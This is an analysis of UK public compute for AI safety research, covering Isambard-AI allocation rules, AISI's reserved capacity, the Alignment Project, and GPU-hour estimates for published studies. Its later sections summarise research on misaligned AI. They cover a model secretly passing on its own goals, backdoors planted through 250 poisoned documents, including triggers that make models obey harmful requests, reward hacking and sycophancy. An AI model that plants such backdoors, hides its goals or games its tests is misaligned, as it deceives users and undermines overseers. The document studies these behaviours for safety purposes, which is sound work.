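A year has 8,760 hours, so Isambard-AI can supply at most:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year

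The call offers 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of that. One maximum award equals 160 chips running continuously for a year, or 3% of the machine. The call could make five awards of that size, with 1 million GPU-hours left over, or 160 of the smallest size. At 40% utilisation, 8 million GPU-hours deliver about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly nine times the FLOP from all the government computer time that CSET counted in the American pilot in August 2024, at the same utilisation.

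The new call absorbed the Innovator route. Its six priority areas are the five sciences plus "AI for scientific discovery", and the guidance lists the Innovator route's old subjects, such as novel algorithms and early-stage products, under that last area. The change matters to safety researchers because, under the roadmap, large projects could apply through either of the first two tracks, only one of which was tied to particular sciences. Since the merger, general AI research has had to fit a science priority to win more than the 10,000 hours available through Gateway or, for small companies, the 20,000 available through Rapid Access.

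The terms also depend on the type of applicant. Only research organisations may do fundamental research. A company, or a non-academic body doing applied work, must pay part of the project's costs because British subsidy law limits the share the state can cover. For feasibility studies and industrial research, computer time can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's eligible costs and 60% of a medium-sized one's. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limits are 45% and 35%.

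Suppose a small safety company wins the minimum award of 50,000 GPU-hours for industrial research. At the rental price of $3.11 used earlier, the time is worth about $156,000. If UKRI values it at that price, the project's total costs must be at least $222,000, and the company must cover the remaining $67,000. Salaries can presumably count towards that share, so it is manageable for a group that already has funding. For the maximum award, the company's share would be nearly $1.9 million.

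### An alignment proposal in the call

A hypothetical university group has built a method for detecting hidden objectives in language models. To test it, the group wants to train 20 models, each with 7 billion parameters and on 500 billion tokens. The researchers will plant a hidden objective in half of them during training. By the rule of thumb given earlier, each model takes about 14,600 GPU-hours, so all 20 take 292,000. The group asks for 350,000 to allow for failed runs. That equals 80 chips running for six months and would cost about $1.1 million to rent.

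The group first needs an eligible leader. On academic projects this must be an employee at the level of lecturer or equivalent, so a postdoctoral researcher who had the idea would normally need a senior colleague to front it. (Gateway has no such rule and lets research software engineers lead.)

UKRI staff then check whether the proposal is within the call's remit. Safety isn't one of the six priority areas, so the group has to apply under AI for scientific discovery and present its detector as a novel algorithm or software tool. The guidance doesn't say whether such a tool has to serve science, so a strict reader could object that a lie detector for chatbots doesn't help scientists study nature. The group could reduce that risk by testing its method on models that run laboratory experiments, but that would mean changing its research to suit the call.

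Other applicants review the proposals that pass this check. Each applicant scores up to five other proposals and gives written feedback on them. If an applicant misses the review deadline, their own proposal is automatically rejected. UKRI divides applicants into pools so that nobody's scores can affect the ranking of their own proposal, which removes the incentive to mark down a rival.

This method, known as distributed peer review, is fast. Applicants could start work as early as 24 August, less than six weeks after the deadline. But it also means the reviewers have similar expertise to the applicants. In a call for fusion, medicine and materials, most reviewers probably work on those subjects and use AI as a tool. They can judge whether a training plan is realistic but may not know which alignment problems are open or why a particular test would be new. The two earlier calls for large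 projects used panels of independent experts instead.

Reviewers apply four criteria:

1. **Fit with a priority area, and credible results.** Here the alignment proposal is weakest. Its link to a priority is indirect, and the call's stated scope includes "real-world outcomes and economic value". The experiment would be just as informative if the detector failed, but a reviewer comparing it with a cancer project may not see failure as a good outcome.
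2. **Ambition, novelty, or an opportunity that needs AIRR.** The proposal does well on this one. Few university groups can spend $1.1 million on chips, and a company that trains its own models has little reason to give outsiders 20 controlled copies.
3. **Past use of GPUs, and evidence that progress depends on more of them.** This depends on the group's record. Results from smaller models, perhaps from a Gateway award, would show both that the code works and that size is now the obstacle. A new group without such results would struggle.
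4. **Ethics and responsible research.** Safety researchers should find this easy to write, though the group would need a plan for keeping its deliberately deceptive models out of circulation. The guidance gives no weights for the criteria, so a strong answer here may not make up for a poor fit with the priorities.

The scores place each proposal in one of three tiers. UKRI awards GPU time to the top tier first, drawing lots if there isn't enough for every proposal. Any remaining time goes to the middle tier, again partly by lot, until it runs out. Proposals in the bottom tier get nothing. Each pool of reviewers has its own share of the GPU-hours. If there were four equal pools, each would have 2 million GPU-hours, and a single maximum award would use 70% of a pool's share. The group's request for 350,000 GPU-hours would be easier to fit in.

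The alignment proposal could plausibly end up in the middle tier, with high marks for need and low marks for fit. The lottery would then help it, because it would have the same chance as fusion projects of similar quality, whereas a strict ranking would put it behind all of them for a slightly lower fit score. If an equal draw funded ten of 40 middle-tier proposals, each would have a one in four chance. But the lottery includes only proposals that reviewers rate as competitive, so it wouldn't help one that they considered off topic.

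A group that wins time can't delay its start by much. UKRI limits how fast each project can use its hours and can pause access for urgent national needs. A team training models for weeks at a time would have to save its progress often.

### Who has won time

In its first year, Isambard-AI ran about 1,000 projects for more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The article describes ten of these projects, two of which concern AI safety. The research group Geodesic Research worked with AISI on one, and AISI worked with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the other. The university chose the ten to show variety, so they don't indicate what share of the work concerns safety. Both safety projects involve AISI, which has its own capacity, so they are weak evidence of how safety proposals do in open competition.

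The ten projects differ widely in size. An air pollution model needed two days on eight chips, which is 384 GPU-hours. A study of financial forecasting used 50,000 GPU-hours, a project on first-person video used 180,000, and one on language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages used more than half a million. Prima Mente, a company working on dementia, got 1 million through the Sovereign AI Unit, about 2,600 times as much as the pollution model. The University of Bristol doesn't give GPU-hours for either safety project.

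BIST published a fuller account of AIRR's users in November 2026. This evaluation, by the consultants London Economics, covers the programme's set-up and first phase of operation and includes a user survey. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of those surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths of users credited AIRR with leading to new innovations, products or services. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure.

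These are good results, but they come from people who won time and would like to win more. A survey of users can't show whether the rules turned away good proposals, and a safety researcher would most want to hear from rejected applicants. Salmon's account doesn't break down the 414 projects by research area, so it doesn't show how many were about safety.

### Enough capacity, but oversubscribed calls

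London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet its users' demand during the study period. The University of Bristol says that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. The two statements probably refer to different things, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

Safety researchers who apply to a call compete for its allocation of GPU-hours, which is only part of the machine's capacity, so they face competition even when the machine isn't full. If applicants to the open access call had requested 16 million GPU-hours, for example, they would have asked for twice what was on offer but only a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The machine can also have spare chips because new projects often spend their first weeks getting code to run. Its usage doesn't reflect demand from rejected applicants, because they never join the queue for chips.

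Timing explains some of the difference too. The evaluation covered the early phase, and London Economics added that demand already appeared to be reaching the system's limits as further allocations began, especially those through Sovereign AI. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications to the start-up route in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. That is 1.4 times Isambard-AI's entire annual capacity. UKRI now limits new awards even on Gateway, the smallest route, according to how many are running and how busy the machines are.

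Bristol doesn't publish figures for how oversubscribed the calls were, and as the operator of the machine it has an interest in showing strong demand. The Sovereign AI figure overstates how much time companies would use, since asking for free time takes little effort. But the figure is large enough that demand would still be high even if companies used much less than they asked for.

According to Salmon, a second report for BIST, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimates that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand. These figures are inconsistent if the 15% refers to hours, because national programmes would then have to supply at least 5 billion hours a year, more than 100 times Isambard-AI's maximum. The percentage may instead reflect the answers of surveyed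 users, many of whom already used national machines. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academics' usage, so university safety groups are more exposed than companies to changes in how AIRR divides its time.

In June 2026, four months before Zenith joined the programme, the government doubled the computing time for start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Fund. DSIT planned to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. Until new machines arrive, extra hours for one track have to come from idle time or from the other tracks.

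## Compute reserved for the UK AI Security Institute and its grantees

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, doesn't have to enter these competitions. In Action 5 of its 2025 roadmap, DSIT guaranteed AISI "dedicated compute access" to AIRR.

AISI may use the compute time to evaluate and red-team foundation models and to analyse the risks of frontier AI. It allocates the capacity according to its own needs and plans. DSIT justified this by saying that AISI has to work "independently, flexibly, and at scale", on reliable machines in secure surroundings. The department added that AISI would stay accountable for how it uses the time, but described no reporting requirement.

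The government grant for Isambard-AI has supported safety research since it began in October 2023. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to the grant, lists research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", along with research by universities, non-profits and public bodies, including AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. AI safety is the only research subject listed. The grant runs until December 2029 and does not set a share of the machine's compute for any user.

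### The size of the reservation

DSIT's roadmap gives no number of chips or hours for AISI. A written statement to the UK Parliament repeated the promise of dedicated access. In 2026, ministers told MPs how many chips Isambard-AI has and how many projects it was running (more than 350 in January, according to Parallel Parliament), but not how its time is divided between users. Salmon's account of the government's evaluation has no figure for AISI either. A figure may exist elsewhere, for example in a reply to a freedom of information request.

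The government has published a limit per company and the total hours that applicants requested for the Sovereign AI Unit's track. Without comparable figures for AISI, the best available substitute is to calculate how much compute different shares of Isambard-AI would provide. The shares in this table are only illustrative.

| Share of Isambard-AI | Chips | GPU-hours a year | Rental value at $3.11 | For comparison |
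|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 477,000 | $1.5 million | A third of the largest award in the 2026 open access call |
| 5% | 272 | 2.4 million | $7.4 million | 30% of that whole call |
| 20% | 1,090 | 9.5 million | $30 million | More than that whole call |

If AISI's share of AIRR is 1%, a single university project could have more computer time than the institute, whereas at 20% AISI would probably be the largest safety user of public compute in the three programmes. Without the figure, outsiders can't work out how much of AIRR goes to safety research, or whether AISI's share is too small for its work or partly unused while other researchers wait.

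How much compute AISI gets also depends on the form of the guarantee, which might be a fixed number of hours, a percentage of the machine or priority in the queue. If DSIT's planned expansion goes ahead, AISI's time would grow about twentyfold by 2030 under a percentage guarantee, while a fixed number of hours would fall to about a twentieth of its present share of capacity.

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited organisations to host a £750 million AIRR supercomputer, with a first phase in early 2028. Much of the money is for chips that specialise in inference (running trained models). That would suit AISI, because evaluating a model mostly means running it many times. DSIT will keep control of who uses the system. Its invitation mentions the Sovereign AI mission and the AI for Science programme but not AISI, so it doesn't settle whether any of the compute will be reserved for the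 institute.

### Reserved chips don't come with models

AISI has a good argument for guaranteed compute. In July 2026 it warned that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent that fails to break into a system in ten attempts might succeed in a thousand, so an evaluator with only enough compute for ten could declare the model safer than it is.

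For the most capable closed models, however, most of that computing normally happens on the developer's machines. AISI can use Isambard-AI to work on open-weight models and small models of its own, but it can't run a closed model there without access to the weights.

AISI also has no legal power to demand that companies submit models for testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but points out that those tests rely on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. President Trump had banned American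 companies from testing models at AISI and lifted the ban in mid-October, according to *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (Meese, 2026), a Norwegian news report. More chips would not have helped AISI test the withheld models during those weeks.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's main fund for researchers outside government is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping AI systems from taking harmful actions and on designing systems that don't attempt them. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, UKRI and Canada's AI safety institute.

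The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. By then, new backers had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. An even split would give each project £450,000.

Applicants first sent a short outline. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for judging it:

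1. relevance to the fund's aims
2. feasibility within the time and budget
3. originality
4. "actionability", meaning concrete results that developers, regulators or other researchers can use
5. the team's ability to deliver

A proposal had to pass all five. Alignment was the subject of the call, so applicants didn't have to tie it to another science, as they did in AIRR's open access call. Shortlisted applicants then spent three to four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher. A separate panel assessed the final versions, so those researchers didn't judge projects they had helped to write. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

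Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more, and cover all eligible costs, including salaries, so they suit safety groups that need staff as well as compute. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), most projects should last between six months and two years. Researchers may live in any country, and AISI may match an independent researcher with an organisation that can administer the grant. Companies can also apply, but they may receive equity investment instead of a grant.

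AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after a project has reported on its milestones, so a small non-profit has to cover its first bills itself. Grantees own what they develop but must license it to the Alignment Project free of charge. AISI decides any restrictions on publication case by case. For a team that finds a dangerous weakness, this could work better than the American pilot's requirement that all results be publishable.

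There is no second round at present. When AISI announced the 60 grantees, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August, AISI's website for *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason. AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

### What the cloud credits would buy

The launch offer included up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits, or $6.5 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. That would buy about 1.1 million H100-hours at the $5.97 an hour that Amazon charged for prepaid blocks in 2025, or 2.1 million at the late-2026 market price of $3.11. If the credits were split evenly among 60 projects, each would get between 18,000 and 35,000 hours. That is more than the 10,000 hours of AIRR's Gateway route and less than the 50,000-hour minimum of its open access call.

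An even split is unlikely because the projects need very different amounts of computing. AISI's announcement describes one, led by economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, that applies the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. It may need hardly any GPUs. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to test a more predictable training method on models of a meaningful size, and they could use a large share of the credits.

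AISI has since described the compute differently. In August 2025 it told applicants it had a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers", and that they could ask for dedicated hardware if security or safety required it. A year later it offered "dedicated cloud computing and API credits" on its website, without giving a total. AISI hasn't said in these announcements how much of the £5 million grantees have received.

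C2D3's *AI Safety Institute* describes an earlier AISI programme that also offered computing resources "where needed", alongside seed grants of £200,000 for work on protecting society's critical systems from AI risks.

### Why the fund uses a private cloud

The Alignment Project, a government fund, offers Amazon's computers even though Isambard-AI went into full service in the same month that AISI launched the project. AISI gives no reason for this choice in its guidance for applicants.

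DSIT wants AIRR's commercial cloud capacity to handle peaks in demand, run finished models, add flexibility and open the programme to a wider range of users. To help widen access, the 2026 *Cloud access call* aimed to support about 20 British companies with up to £8 million of credits in total and help from software engineers. DSIT gave these reasons for AIRR, so applying them to the Alignment Project is an inference.

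The reasons below are also inferences, though each rests on documented facts.

AWS is one of the fund's backers, so it probably donated at least some of the credits. An hour on Isambard-AI costs the public £1.05 to £1.26, so the number of hours that £5 million of credits buys would cost between £1.1 million and £2.6 million there. Buying the credits would therefore cost the state roughly two to four times as much as using its own machine, but accepting them as a gift costs it nothing.

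**Many grantees work abroad.** The Yale, MIT and Stanford researchers would not qualify for AIRR's open routes unless they moved the work to a British partner, but they can use a commercial cloud from their own offices.

**Some experiments need closed models.** A researcher who wants to know whether a leading commercial model deceives its users has to query that model. Time on Isambard-AI cannot replace the API credits that pay for those queries.

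**Cloud time is easier to start using.** AISI wanted projects to begin about two weeks after grantees signed their agreements, whereas an AIRR Gateway application takes about a month. A two-year alignment project would outlast an award from the open access call, so the team would have to reapply. Grantees using a commercial cloud can also avoid rebuilding their software for Arm processors.

Without compute credits, a grantee paid in arrears would have to pay the cloud bill first and claim it back. Buying chips isn't a good alternative, because the grant doesn't cover equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends.

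Location and closed models are the strongest of these explanations, because Isambard-AI can't meet either need under its present rules. But neither explains why British grantees who train open models should use Amazon. The government could have attached AIRR time to their grants, as UKRI did for its Turing AI Pioneer fellows. Those fellows first use a Gateway award to test their code and can apply for more time through other routes. British alignment grantees can apply to Gateway too, but the Alignment Project doesn't guarantee them any public machine time.

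Private donations may soon provide much more computing for British safety research than AWS did. Nvidia has promised the UK $250 million of computing over five years, according to Meese, who cites Reuters. The computing is for testing the safety of AI agents and helping British researchers strengthen safeguards on more powerful systems. At $3.11 an hour, $50 million a year would buy 16 million H100-hours, a third of what Isambard-AI can supply and twice what the open access call offered to all sciences. The number will be lower if Nvidia values the computing at a higher hourly price. Meese doesn't report how AISI and outside researchers will share the computing.

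### In-house time and outside access

The UK now supports safety research in three quite different ways.

| | AISI's reserved track | 2026 AI open access call | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work | AISI | UKRI, using scores from other applicants | AISI and the other funders |
| Where researchers may work | Not stated | UK | Any country, subject to checks |
| Place of safety research | The purpose of the track | Not a named priority | The purpose of the fund |
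| Computer time | Amount not stated | 50,000–1.4 million GPU-hours per project | Up to £5 million in credits across the fund at launch |
| Money for staff | From AISI's own budget | None | Within grants of £50,000 to £1 million |
| Length | No end date stated | 6 or 12 months | Usually 6–24 months |

Reserving compute for a government institute is easiest to justify when the work is urgent or secret. A company that lends AISI an unreleased model may plan to launch it within weeks, so a test that waits for the next call for applications would be useless. The results can include working methods for getting dangerous help from a model, which AISI would not want on a machine with thousands of other users unless it could keep them separate. AISI also says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, so its chips are less likely to sit idle while someone learns to run a large job.

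Outside researchers bring a wider range of ideas. The 60 Alignment Project grantees work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and a single institute would struggle to hire across all of them. Outside researchers can also check AISI's findings, though this requires computer time that AISI doesn't control. They also depend less on developers' goodwill. AISI needs that goodwill for early access, so it has a reason to be careful about publishing results that embarrass the companies. A university group studying an open-weight model doesn't face the same pressure. There is no evidence here that AISI has held anything back.

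Tests of unreleased models belong in AISI, since few outsiders can get the models. The case for giving outside researchers access to compute is stronger for basic alignment research, which needs less secrecy and benefits more from many independent attempts.

The Alignment Project isn't fully independent of the developers, however. OpenAI provided about a fifth of its £27 million, Anthropic is also a backer, and funders may apply their own criteria when they score proposals. A researcher planning to expose a flaw in one of those companies' models might prefer compute time from UKRI, which has no such stake, but would then be applying to a call that doesn't prioritise safety. Outside support is also less secure than AISI's guarantee, which has no stated end date. Applicants who missed the Alignment Project's first round have no second round to enter.

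## Safety experiments run on Isambard-AI

Three published studies, all involving AISI staff, show most clearly how safety researchers have used Isambard-AI. One tests whether stories about AI affect the behaviour of a model that reads them, another measures how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, and the third examines whether a popular training method makes misaligned models better or worse. Only one paper reports its GPU-hours, but all three include enough detail to estimate them.

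### Good and bad stories about AI

Language models learn from web text, some of which describes AI systems that lie, scheme or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models learn this behaviour from such text in *Alignment Pretraining*. Geodesic Research, a project of Meridian Cambridge, led the work with co-authors at AISI and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge.

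The team needed models that differed only in what they had read about AI, so they trained their own. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents in a stage known as midtraining. There were four versions:

- an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary text
- a filtered model, trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI (about 9% of the web text)
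- a model that also read synthetic documents about AIs choosing harmful actions, which made up about 1% of its training text
- a model that read the same amount about AIs facing similar choices and behaving well

They then gave each model 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between building in its developers' goals and secretly passing on its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The team wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

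| Version | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Good stories added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence, because a model could do well on the covered situations by remembering what the AI in the documents did. Good stories also had a large effect in that column. Bad stories had no effect there, and raised misalignment by only six points in the situations they described. The University of Bristol overstates the effect of bad stories when it reports that bad role models produced deception and power-seeking.

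Developers train their models further before release, which could erase what the models learned earlier. To test this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on the same 2.15 million conversations, then trained them on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

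Adding good stories at the very end of training also worked. With 500 million tokens of them, less than 0.1% of all the training text, the finished model was at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the stories were included throughout training.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their tests had models pick one of two options in a single exchange, which is very different from acting over many steps with real tools, something models this small can't do. The team had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of the smaller gaps between versions may be due to chance. Their later training was simpler than what leading companies use, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse rather than deception or power-seeking. Training on good stories also lowered scores on seven ability tests by two to four points on average. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which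 a model trained on one narrow bad habit misbehaves much more widely.

The rule of thumb puts one training run at:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 15,800 GPU-hours

The paper reports about 20,000 H100-hours per full run, which implies the chips ran at 32% of their peak instead of the assumed 40%. The unfiltered model reused a checkpoint from earlier work, which left the team at least three full runs to do. Those three runs took 60,000 GPU-hours, worth about $187,000 at the late-2026 rental price of $3.11 per hour, and the late-stage versions took a few thousand more hours. Some of this work may have run elsewhere, because in the acknowledgements the team thanks Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for computing as well as the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI.

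Follow-up work can need much less compute. The late-stage version added a billion tokens of training to an existing model, which takes about 36 GPU-hours at the paper's rate. The smallest UK award could cover hundreds of variations for a group that starts from Geodesic's released models. According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has used Geodesic's synthetic documents in its experiments.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

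*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get such documents into a model's training data. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard targets. For the model in the study, 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used.

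The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, with three models for each combination. The backdoor was harmless and was designed to make a model write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase.

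The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The team measured success by how much less predictable the model's writing became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale is already noticeable, and every model given 250 or more documents finished above 200.

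In a smaller set of experiments, the team fine-tuned two already trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which the team varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The danger to real products is less clear. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and imitated safety training almost removed the backdoor from one of the models. An attacker may therefore need far fewer documents than previously thought to plant a backdoor, but the study does not show how to keep it in place until release.

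Souly and colleagues give no total for their computing. The table estimates it at 40% utilisation.

| Parameters | Standard training text | GPU-hours per standard run | Runs | GPU-hours for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 30 | 27 | 900 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 330 | 27 | 10,500 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 4,100 | 9 | 36,800 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 14,100 | 9 | 126,800 |

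The total is about 175,000 GPU-hours, or $544,000 at the same rental price. Nine models account for almost three-quarters of it. A study that stopped at models with 2 billion parameters would have cost about $35,000, but it could not have shown the paper's main point, that the number stays the same as models grow.

The acknowledgements credit Isambard-AI's staff but don't specify which experiments ran there. The experiments that continued the training of Pythia, an open model family, ran on Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham. GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on OpenAI's servers. That leaves the work on the 72 models and the fine-tuning of Llama as the experiments that may have run on Isambard-AI.

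According to the paper's contribution statement, Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the experiments on the 72 models with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, while Alexandra Souly of AISI ran most of the others. Anthropic also has its own chips, so it may well have trained the 72 models itself, with only the Llama work done on Isambard-AI. However, the University of Bristol presents the 250-document finding as the result of a study that used Isambard-AI.

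The two readings imply very different amounts of compute. If each training example were 1,000 tokens long, the biggest Llama job would take about three GPU-hours, and 300 jobs of that size would take about 1,000. Isambard-AI's contribution is therefore somewhere between 1,000 and 175,000 GPU-hours. On this evidence, the study is a weak example of public compute making a large safety experiment possible.

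### Does agreeing with itself make a model safer?

Consistency training teaches a model to produce outputs that agree with one another. In one version, the model answers a question several times, software selects the answer in which the model was most confident, and the model trains on it. Developers like such methods because they need few human-written examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), by Africa and Mani of AISI, examines what happens when the model already has an undesirable behaviour.

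The experiments used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on bad examples to give it a fault, which was measured again after one of seven consistency methods was applied. The paper covers 602 runs.

| Fault | What the model does | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves widely after narrow training on risky financial advice | 72% |
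| Reward hacking | Games the test instead of doing the task | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Relies on an accidental pattern in its training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

If consistency training had no systematic effect, every figure would be near 50%. Africa and Mani attribute the gap to how stable each fault is. A sycophantic model praises and agrees however the question is phrased, so training it to agree with itself strengthens the habit. Reward hacking takes many forms that don't reinforce one another. When Africa and Mani compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, the reward-hacking answers differed about ten times as much as the sycophantic ones.

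In a control experiment, training a model on its own first answer, without choosing between answers, reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as the consistency methods did, and it didn't increase sycophancy. Much of the benefit seems to come from retraining the model on its own writing, while the harm seems to come from choosing between answers.

The sycophancy result may also matter less for finished assistants. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points on average in the Llama base models but made almost no difference in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The faults were artificial, AI judges did much of the scoring, and the 70-billion-parameter models had one run per combination instead of five.

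Two of the seven methods act directly on the model's predictions or internal activity, and they cut reward hacking by about 50 points. But the models trained this way scored only 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Some of them may have stopped cheating because they had lost most of their general ability.

The rule of thumb gives a poor estimate for jobs this small. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 500 examples of about 500 tokens each should take a minute and a half on one GPU by that rule, but Africa and Mani report 20 minutes on two. Loading the model, working in small batches and running tests probably take up most of the time, so the reported run times are a better guide.

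For an 8-billion-parameter model, a run through all the stages takes 70 to 130 minutes on two GPUs, or 2.3 to 4.3 GPU-hours. The largest models need four GPUs and about three times as long. At these rates, all 602 runs would take 1,900 to 3,500 GPU-hours. The paper also reports that 100 runs finish in 6 to 12 hours with ten jobs running at once, which suggests a total about half as large, perhaps because many runs share the same faulty starting model. A reasonable estimate is 1,000 to 3,500 GPU-hours, or $3,000 to $11,000, excluding side experiments. The smallest UK award would cover this several times over.

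The paper acknowledges the Bristol centre for access to Isambard but describes the chips used as H200s, a separate Nvidia product from the GH200s in Isambard-AI. "H200" is probably a typo for "GH200", though some of the work may have run on another cluster.

### A fourth paper, and the question of access

Geodesic Research has since published another safety study that used Isambard, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). It addresses the problem that good stories had failed to solve. Developers often have training data that teaches something useful and something harmful together. The team invented a token, taught a 120-billion-parameter model that AIs may misbehave only in a mode marked by that token, and then trained it on harmful advice with the token present. They hoped the bad behaviour would stay inside that mode.

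The method partly worked. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special preparation. It also kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But an ordinary written instruction worked better, and needed no new token or extra midtraining. The results didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour.

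The preparation used about 860 million tokens per model. At 40% utilisation, that would take 430 GPU-hours even if every parameter were active on every token, so the experiment used relatively few GPU-hours despite the model's size.

This paper is also the only one of the four with direct evidence of how the team got to use Isambard-AI. O'Brien and colleagues credit AISI with granting them access.

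| Study | Estimated GPU-hours | Share run on Isambard-AI | AISI's part | Evidence on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | At least 60,000 | Unknown; two other donors of computing | One co-author | Thanks the Bristol centre |
| Souly and colleagues | 175,000 for the 72 models | Unknown | Lead author and others | None |
| Africa and Mani | 1,000–3,500 | Probably all | Both authors | Thanks the Bristol centre |
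| O'Brien and colleagues | About 430 per 120-billion-parameter model | Unknown | One co-author | Credits AISI |

The standard acknowledgement doesn't show the access route. It gives the operator, the funders and a reference number, ST/AIRR/I-A-I/1023, which evidently identifies the machine rather than a particular award. Souly and colleagues print that number, and so do papers on different subjects: *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), about training on historical text; *STILTS-NLI* (2026), about a plain-language interface for the STILTS software; *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026); and *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026).

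All four safety studies most likely ran on AISI's reserved capacity. Each has at least one AISI author, and Geodesic's second paper shows that AISI can give outside partners access to the machine. The timing of the poisoning study also fits, since it came out in October 2025, only three months after Isambard-AI went into full service. The University of Bristol's own share is a less likely source, since none of the four papers lists an author there. Geodesic's first study could have received its hours through an open call, although just one of its training runs would have used twice the hours in a Gateway award.

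If AISI did supply the time, its reservation supports outside groups as well as in-house testing, but only groups that AISI chooses to work with. None of the four papers comes from a safety group that had no connection to AISI and won its time in open competition.

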